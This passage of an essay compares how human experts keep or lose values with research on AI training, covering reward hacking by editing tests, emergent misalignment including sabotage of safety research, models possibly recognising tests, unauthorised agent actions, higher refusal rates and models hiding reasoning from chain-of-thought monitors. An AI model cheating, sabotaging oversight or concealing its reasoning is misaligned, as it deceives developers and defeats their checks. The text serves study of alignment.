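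Hojat defines empathy as a mainly cognitive ability to understand a patient's suffering, together with the ability to communicate that understanding and an intention to help. A tired student who still wants patients to recover may score lower on a questionnaire based on this definition because he has stopped trying to convey concern or has learned how seldom he can help.

Training can dampen a reaction that looks innate. In 2007 Yawei Cheng, Jean Decety and colleagues showed videos of needles entering people's skin to doctors who practised acupuncture and to people who had no experience of it. Brain regions that respond to other people's pain became active in the non-practitioners but not in the doctors. The doctors presumably still cared whether their patients were in pain, but flinching at every needle would have made them worse at their job.

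### Choosing a profession that fits

Most studies of professional training are hard to interpret because people choose their professions. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of that choice from the effect of what came afterwards. They followed new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Polish migrants to Britain. They measured each group's values soon after the transition began, compared them with those of a suitable comparison group, and measured them again later. Officers have to obey the law and impose it on others, so police work, for instance, should suit people who value conformity and power.

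In all three cases, people's values already suited their new lives at the first measurement. Values changed to fit the new setting most clearly among the migrants, who had changed their country, language, friends and work at once. Bardi and colleagues suggest that someone who has changed only her job can still pursue her other values outside work. A police officer who values independence, for example, can pursue it in her hobbies.

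Bardi and colleagues took their first measurement after the transition had started, so they may have missed some quick adjustment. People may also adjust in advance, as when a teenager who has decided to join the police begins to think like an officer. Other research they review does find that training has an effect. For instance, French-speaking engineering students began with much the same attitudes as students of social science and art but grew more punitive towards criminals during their studies. Young men who joined the military were already less agreeable than others, and became even less agreeable afterwards.

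These changes were modest and graduates went on wanting familiar things, which supports the precedent. But choice explains part of the stability. People tend to enter professions that reward what they already care about, and most can leave. An AI system is more like a conscript than a student, because its developer chooses its tasks, whether or not they fit anything it learned in pretraining.

### Why some equations seem beautiful

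The evidence so far concerns motives that people have before they become experts, but experts also acquire new ones. A mathematician may spend months looking for a shorter proof of a theorem she has already proved, purely because the first proof is ugly, which is a motive hardly anyone without her training would understand.

Zeki, Romaya and colleagues (2014), in *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates*, investigated this taste in 15 young mathematicians, all postgraduates or postdoctoral researchers in London. Each rated 60 equations for beauty at home, then rated them again about two weeks later in a brain scanner. The favourite was Euler's identity,

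1 + e^(iπ) = 0

which connects five fundamental numbers in one short line. An infinite series for 1/π by Srinivasa Ramanujan came last.

Zeki and colleagues found that part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead and above the eyes, was more active for equations that mathematicians considered more beautiful. In earlier experiments, the same area had responded to paintings and music that people found beautiful. Mathematicians tended to find equations more beautiful when they understood them better, with a correlation of 0.41, but the relation between beauty and brain activity remained after the researchers allowed for understanding. Understanding an equation was clearly not enough to make it beautiful to them, since the 333 ratings for equations they said they understood profoundly included 97 "neutral" and 31 "ugly" as well as 205 "beautiful".

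The result is fairly fragile. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Looking at equations of any kind reduced activity in this area below its resting level, and beautiful equations reduced it less. The researchers also compared the mathematicians with people in earlier studies, instead of showing the same people equations, paintings and music.

If the brain-scan finding holds up, both sides can cite it as support. The taste for beautiful equations must be learned in some sense, because 12 people without mathematical training understood almost none of the equations, and nine of them said that even a beautiful one stirred no emotion. Yet the pleasure seems to use the same part of the brain as much older pleasures, so training may have attached an existing reward to a new object. Byrnes thinks learned desires generally work in a similar way. But the area involved, the orbitofrontal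 cortex, belongs to the part of the brain that he says learns from scratch, and it also responds to things like a preferred drink. A scan can show that this area responds to an equation's appeal, but not whether an innate drive, a teacher's enthusiasm or both made the equation appealing.

Zeki has since argued that mathematical beauty has a biological basis. Zeki, Chén and Romaya (2018) reanalyzed the same ratings in *The Biological Basis of Mathematical Beauty* and found that mathematicians agreed more about the equations they rated highly than about the rest. The correlation between an equation's average rating and the spread of its ratings was −0.55 for mathematicians and near zero for other people. They suggest that beautiful equations satisfy a system of logical deduction that all human brains inherit, but they call their evidence only suggestive.

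Shared training is at least as good an explanation. Any mathematics student in London will have heard at least one lecturer call Euler's identity beautiful. Logic alone also explains the ratings poorly, since 3² + 4² = 5² is as logical as any other equation but came joint second from last. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would have to test mathematicians whose teachers had praised different equations.

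### Newton, Haber and Kaczynski

We can learn little from the averages in large studies about the very few people whose abilities have changed the world, or about how much harm such people can do. Isaac Newton is the usual example of a student who surpassed everyone. He also wanted credit, and was spiteful about it. When he and Gottfried Leibniz quarrelled over who had invented calculus first, the Royal Society, of which Newton was president, set up a committee to decide. Newton secretly wrote much of the committee's report, which found in his favour, and later published an anonymous review of the report that also supported his claim.

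The German chemist Fritz Haber did far more good and far more harm than most people. He discovered how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, and the resulting fertiliser now helps to feed billions of people. In April 1915 he personally supervised the release of chlorine gas against French and Algerian troops near Ypres, the first large-scale gas attack of the First World War. His motives were recognisably human. He loved his country, wanted it to win and was proud of the captain's rank that his work earned him. He came from a Jewish family and had converted to Protestantism, and historians often connect his fierce patriotism with a wish to belong.

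Ted Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16. As a graduate student in Michigan, he solved a problem that one of his professors had failed to solve. He resigned a post at Berkeley in 1969, moved to a cabin in Montana, and between 1978 and 1995 killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs. He later justified the attacks as a defence of human freedom against technology, but in his journal in 1971 he had given his motive as personal revenge. Some psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia, which he and others disputed, so his brain may not have been typical.

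All three men are famous, Haber and Kaczynski partly for the harm they did, so their cases cannot show how often great ability leads to harm. They do show that great ability need not replace ordinary motives, and that ordinary motives can lead to serious harm. Haber's case should worry optimists most because he was not unusually cruel. Loyalty, which his friends would have counted among his virtues, was enough to motivate him once he had the knowledge to act on it.

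### A small lead in one field

Even the best experts surpass their teachers by little compared with what they learned from them. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after working on it almost alone for seven years, but he relied on decades of other people's results, and he learned from a proof by Ken Ribet which conjecture he needed. Wiles had gone further than anyone else, but other mathematicians could still follow his argument, and a colleague who checked it in 1993 found a serious gap. Wiles closed the gap the following year with the help of Richard Taylor, his former student.

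Studies of people within this range provide almost no evidence about ability far outside it. A comparison as large as that of Likhanov and colleagues can measure the difference between two groups' average scores on a trait such as callousness to within about 0.08 standard deviations. If, for illustration, the groups were two standard deviations apart in ability and the researchers found no difference in callousness, the data would still allow a change of up to 0.04 standard deviations in callousness for each standard deviation of ability, which is too small to notice among humans. For a mind 50 standard deviations more able, the same rate would add up to about two standard deviations, enough to put an average person among the most callous 2% or so. Even this estimate assumes that the relation stays linear far beyond the human range.

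Experts also surpass other people in only one field. Haber was no better than his neighbours at farming, law or medicine, and he needed the army's cooperation to use his gas. A mathematician with unmatched ability still needs a bank to lend her money and a plumber to fix her pipes. She has practical reasons to stay on good terms with people, whatever she feels about them, and dealing with them constantly exercises those feelings. A system that surpassed people at everything would lose those practical reasons in every field.

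Other people can reward and punish experts too. Newton controlled the Royal Society, but he could not make mathematicians on the Continent accept its verdict. Absolute rulers have come closest to escaping this restraint, and many of them behaved terribly. But they were seldom abler than their subjects, and they still needed soldiers and officials to obey them. Kaczynski lived alone in a cabin, but after newspapers printed his manifesto in 1995, his brother David recognised the ideas and phrasing and told the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski the next spring.

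## Whether trained values last when AI systems go beyond human examples

A language model has no brainstem to keep rewarding it for company or approval after pretraining. If innate drives are what keep an expert's motives human, any human values a model learned from text should be at risk when developers start rewarding it for results. Researchers can test this more directly in models than in people. They can give a model good or bad tendencies at one stage of training, put it through another stage, and measure how much of those tendencies remains.

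### How rewards change a starting tendency

Take a single request to a model, and let y stand for a possible answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model gives that answer with probability π₀(y). Training changes the probability to π(y), and r(y) is the reward for the answer. Developers often want the model to earn more reward without changing too much, so they may add a KL penalty, which charges it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

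KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here Σ means a sum over all possible answers, and the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero if the model has not changed. Training then looks for the probabilities that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

which is the average reward minus the penalty. The positive number β sets how strong the penalty is. The best possible trade-off, written π*, has a simple form:

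π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. Dividing by Z, the sum of the right-hand side over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity being maximised can be rewritten as β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Training can't affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting model cheats on 5% of its programming tasks by editing the tests its code must pass. Cheating earns a reward of 1, while honest work leaves a few tests failing and earns 0.6. Cheating then has a weight of 0.05 × exp(1/β), and honest work 0.95 × exp(0.6/β). With β = 0.4, the weights are about 0.61 and 4.26, so the trained model cheats about 12.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the weights are about 1,101 and 383, and it cheats about 74% of the time.

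The model's starting values still matter, because π₀ is part of the formula, but a large enough difference in reward will overcome them. Suppose better pretraining had cut the odds of cheating by a factor of ten. At β = 0.1, an extra reward for cheating of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, would make the trained model cheat as often as it would have without the better pretraining.

But if cheating and honest work earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the model keeps cheating 5% of the time, no matter how weak the penalty is. Under the earlier update rule for a student's values, a value that brought her no reward faded with practice. In a model trained with this penalty, a value that doesn't affect reward can last indefinitely, but training pushes against a value on every task where it lowers reward.

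Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and some developers use no KL penalty. The formula also assumes that cheating is an isolated habit, which is a poor description of language models.

### When one bad habit brings others

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users want.

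Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report a similar case in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026. They fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers on which higher is better, fell by 0.35. Its score also fell by 0.36 on a general misalignment test and by 0.46 on a set of alignment questions, neither of which concerned medicine.

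A common explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Somebody who knowingly gives dangerous medical advice probably can't be trusted about other things, so training a model to give such advice makes it more likely to act like an untrustworthy person in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite supporting work by Wang and others, who found patterns of activity inside a model that corresponded to toxic characters. Strengthening those patterns increased misbehaviour across a wide range of tasks.

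If this explanation is correct, the optimist is partly right, because models do learn from human text how human traits go together. But learning values this way would also make them fragile in a way that most people's are not. A surgeon who learns to bluff at poker does not usually start lying to her patients. Her innate drives may prevent it, or she may understand that everyone in a poker game has agreed to bluff.

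Developers would rarely train a model on bad advice deliberately, but they might reward cheating by accident. Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the researchers first trained a model on documents about such exploits, then gave it reinforcement learning on tasks with flaws to exploit. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety research.

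The reward r(y) favoured only the cheating. The other behaviour, including the sabotage, came with it because of how the network had learned to connect one kind of behaviour with another. The experiment shows that an ordinary fault in a reward function can damage values that the function doesn't cover. It doesn't show how often a model would discover such exploits unaided, since the researchers had supplied the knowledge.

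MacDiarmid's team also found a remedy, a form of what Wichers and others call inoculation prompting. During training, developers tell the model to do the thing they don't want it to learn. A model that cheats because it was told to is less likely to misbehave later, when the instructions are gone. The same cheating therefore has different effects depending on what it implies about the character who does it, as bluffing does for the surgeon.

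The remedy may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) states in its subtitle that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment "behind contextual triggers". A model might pass every standard test and still misbehave when something in a request resembles its bad training. This is a particular worry with inoculation prompting because it works by tying the bad behaviour to a context.

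### What reinforcement learning leaves alone

Most training for results does not reward anything so obviously bad, and there is good evidence that reinforcement learning can leave a model's other abilities largely intact. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers supplied by someone else. They used both methods to teach a small language model to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and to teach a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

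The language models trained by reinforcement learning did nearly as well as before on six unrelated tests, including ones on general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened the old ones, and the damage was worst in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of how much a model forgot was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images of digits, and 71% in language models. The size of the changes to the model's weights predicted forgetting poorly, as did changes in its internal activity. When they trained the toy network on supervised answers constructed to keep the divergence as small as possible, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning.

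They explain this by noting that reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful answers more likely, so it tends to find a solution close to what the model was already doing. Supervised training may use answers very different from those the model would produce. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, though its analysis suggests that this depends on the starting model. In a simplified setting with bell curves, supervised training could forget less than reinforcement learning if the starting behaviour had a single peak. Reinforcement learning did better when there were several peaks, which is probably closer to how a language model behaves.

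This gives some reason to hope that values learned from people will survive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends the divergence as a practical estimate of how much a model is forgetting. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured abilities, not values. A model that still knows chemistry may have become less honest, just as the psychopathic offenders in the Dutch experiment had committed crimes even though they could tell right from wrong as well as anyone. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to measuring values. After researchers fine-tuned models on school mathematics problems, safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence from the original model grew, though larger models lost less.

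Staying close to the original model also offers less protection on very hard tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions and with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, reinforcement learning ends at the successful behaviour closest to the starting model. For a single problem, the trained model keeps the answers that succeed, in their original proportions, and drops the rest.

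Suppose again that the model cheats 5% of the time and that cheating always passes. If 60% of its honest attempts also pass, cheating accounts for 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6), or about 8%, of the successes. On a problem so hard that only 1% of honest attempts pass, cheating accounts for 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84%. The closest successful model now usually cheats, even though the starting values and the training method are the same.

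Systems that surpass human experts will have trained on many hard problems, because easy ones would teach them little. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that training on very hard objectives can teach a model whose thoughts seem well meaning to bend those thoughts as needed to reach the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. People also reason in this self-serving way, but they do not usually go through millions of rounds of training that reward it.

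### Rewarding good conduct directly

Under the same formula, rewards can also reduce cheating. If careful graders gave honest work a reward of 1 and cheating 0.6, then with β = 0.1 the share of cheating would fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried something like this on a large scale.

They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. They then had a language model write realistic conversations that would test each trait in fields such as health, law and engineering. In one example, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before an important visit in 50 minutes, which would require installing new software while most of the robots are working. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and the other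 95% was ordinary training. A comparison model had the same amount of training, all of it ordinary.

The researchers tested both models on 53 evaluations that other people had built or that OpenAI already used. The model with the extra training did better on 44 of them and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Both models were asked how to improve a program for detecting abusive comments when the only test was a high score. The comparison model suggested making the program report a fixed score without training anything. The model with the extra training suggested training a real classifier and measuring its actual predictions.

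In a stricter test, the special conversations were all about health. That model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which still leaves a great deal of cheating. So good behaviour can spread from a narrow area, much as bad behaviour does.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked, so exposure to the same dilemmas was evidently not enough. The result resembles Byrnes's claim that people get information from observation and motives from reward, although here the reward came from graders with written criteria rather than from anything like a human drive.

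The earlier proposal was to keep a tenth of every training batch for maintaining a model's character. In this experiment, a twentieth of the training was enough to improve conduct while the rest rewarded other things, and the model did no worse on the tests of science, mathematics and programming. But good conduct was rewarded throughout, so most of these results can't show whether the values would last after those rewards stopped, as Allport claimed a workman's high standards do.

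Two further tests bear on that question. When the researchers began a conversation with instructions to give bad medical advice, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with the special training fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. As in the experiment described above, they also took a model that had received the special training and fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its medical score fell by 0.31, almost as much as the comparison model's, but its score on the general misalignment test fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model.

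Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the second comparison was not fair, because the model that deteriorated so badly had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning. A large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have made it just as resistant. They also warn that if training can entrench a good character, it might entrench a bad one.

The specially trained model may have scored better partly because it refused more requests, or because it had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. It refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, though it still did better on the questions both models answered. To check whether it was recognising tests, the researchers looked at 16 evaluations based on real conversations with users. The model did better on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 percentage points. The improvement therefore seems partly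 real, but the larger figure from all 53 evaluations may overstate how much ordinary use would change.

These tests don't show why the model behaves well. A model that cared about honesty would pass them, and so would a model that had learned which answers graders prefer, as long as it expected someone to check. The harmful instructions are more informative because they give a model that is faking good behavior a reason to stop, but it might also treat them as another test.

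The failures are equally limited evidence of what is possible. In all these experiments, the reward depended on what the model produced, such as an answer or a passed test. No developer has yet tried a working version of Byrnes's Approval Reward, which would respond to what the model was thinking. When rewarding results makes a model less honest, that shows a weakness in the reward, and a different reward might preserve honesty.

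### Building values into pretraining

Training with rewards begins from an existing model, so developers can also try to improve that model. Most pretraining text is about people, but some is about AI systems, and much of that describes them deceiving or attacking their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AI systems described in their training text.

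Researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, on 500 billion fragments of text. One model got ordinary text, and another got text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AI systems faced important decisions. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. In one question, it had to choose whether to build a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own.

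The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, adding stories of bad AI systems raised it to 51%, and adding stories of good AI systems lowered it to 9%. The improvement from the good stories was about as large on questions the stories were not based on, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

These results complicate the comparison with human students. All four models learned from enormous amounts of text by and about people, yet changing a small part of it that concerned AI greatly changed their choices. A model that plays an AI assistant evidently draws on what it has read about AI assistants as well as human motives in general. Human apprentices hear stories about pupils who turn on their teachers, but they can also watch real apprentices at work.

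The effect lasted through the next stage of training, in which Tice and colleagues taught the models to follow instructions and to prefer better answers. Given an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AI systems chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where Byrnes expects trouble. The text about good AI systems also did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

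OpenAI researchers included the missing stage in an experiment reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. They started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on about 230,000 of the documents about good AI systems, another on the same number about bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then had supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, but no safety training.

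On questions like those Tice and colleagues had used, the three models still differed in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the model that had read about good AI systems and the one that had read about bad ones behaved about equally well on most tests. Both did at least as well as the third model. On tasks where the models acted by themselves, the three did not differ significantly on average. The researchers suggest that reading about good or bad conduct may mainly make the subject more prominent to a model.

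This weakens the idea that early lessons keep a model's character stable. It also gives pessimists little support, because training for results did not make these models steadily worse. Their conduct improved on all but one of the conversation tests as reinforcement learning went on, even though nobody was rewarding good conduct. OpenAI notes that using more documents, or introducing them earlier, might have had a stronger effect.

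In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried introducing values earlier. They had another model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging the content of each against a written set of principles. The comments added about 0.55% to the text. The researchers trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on them only near the end, but both models learned from exactly the same text overall.

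The model trained on the comments from the start followed the principles better and made better choices in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. In those dilemmas, it gave most weight to truthfulness and justice. The model trained on the comments late gave most weight to learning and creativity, as did models never trained on them. Late training was enough to make a model resist users' attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Early training had an advantage in avoiding risky choices, which grew from about 4 percentage points in a model of 1.7 billion parameters to 19 in one of 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text.

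Tice and colleagues found that documents added only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well (15.2% bad choices after later training, compared with 13.2%), which weakens the comparison between early training and a good childhood. The studies may disagree because Minder and colleagues gave their model a voice to adopt, while Tice and colleagues gave theirs stories about others. Much of the voice's benefit disappeared when later training examples did not match it. These comparisons used only supervised training after pretraining, so they don't show whether the values would survive reinforcement learning.

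Early lessons can also affect how a model understands later ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave models documents that discussed the principles they were supposed to follow, then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which principles they had read about. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite another 2026 study, *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that documents explaining the reasons for good conduct helped more than demonstrations alone. Some of that benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is the most direct evidence that trained values persist, though a good deal of the benefit may have been lost.

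Pachocki writes that values drawn from pretraining tend not to last through further optimisation, while values that developers reward directly can fail in situations that training did not cover. OpenAI uses both methods, along with others that fall between them.

### Models that outdo human experts

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes attributed 99% of language models' skilful behaviour to imitation and 1% to everything after pretraining. He added that training on problems with checkable answers might one day grow enough to make this split wrong, and that people should then worry more about deception.

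By 2026, models had passed most human experts on some mathematics benchmarks. In September of that year, Pachocki wrote that machine intelligence was starting to exceed human intelligence "in transformative ways". Byrnes had repeated his view in February, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where he attributed models' abilities almost entirely to pretraining. A commenter replied that developers' growing use of reinforcement learning should at least make Byrnes less sure. The studies Byrnes cited on how little reinforcement learning contributes were from 2025, before the strongest of these models.

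A high score can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show where an ability came from. Byrnes's way of counting also makes the estimate hard to refute. He compares a trained model with one that produces random text, so pretraining gets the credit for everything from spelling to algebra. Suppose a random model would solve a research problem with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, pretraining raises this to 10⁻¹⁰, and later training raises it to a half. Pretraining then accounts for 40 of the roughly 50 factors of ten, or about 80%. That is well below 99%, but it still gives pretraining most of the credit for solving a problem that the model would almost never solve without the later training.

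As with Byrnes's made-up figures, the percentage matters less for motives than how strongly the later training can select among patterns of behaviour. Here that training could select one pattern in several billion, including a rare, ruthless one if it solved more problems.

The mathematics results challenge Byrnes's dilemma, in which a system either imitates people and stays near their level or goes far beyond them and becomes ruthless. Models have surpassed most experts in at least one field, so researchers can look for signs of ruthlessness in them. Byrnes could fairly answer that solving benchmark problems set by other people is far from inventing new sciences for centuries without help. A model can surpass most mathematicians at such problems and still be closer to the imitators than to the systems he fears.

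The developers' reports are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning signs in the model's alignment, and the company had rated the alignment risk from its more capable Claude Fable 5 as very low. Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Later in September, however, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved in internal tests. So conduct seems not to have collapsed as the models became more capable, but it hasn't reliably improved either. The companies were judging their own products, and they may have caught only some of the problems.

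During 2026 several companies' models also took actions that nobody had authorised. Pachocki notes that in one such case OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking other limits they had learned elsewhere. Their behaviour looks like that of agents that had learned separate prohibitions and followed the ones they had practised. Agents that valued only success would have had little reason to keep the rule, unless manipulation would not have helped, and agents with a firm sense of what their developers wanted would have kept to the other limits too.

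Pachocki gives a further reason to expect conduct to fall behind ability. Current methods generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. A computer can often check whether a proof is right, but one of the hardest things for developers to measure is whether a model would behave decently if it were sure that nobody was watching.

Developers have mainly checked a model's motives by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning directly, so that the model has no incentive to disguise it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without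 writing anything down. As a result, the motives of the most capable models are becoming the hardest to check.
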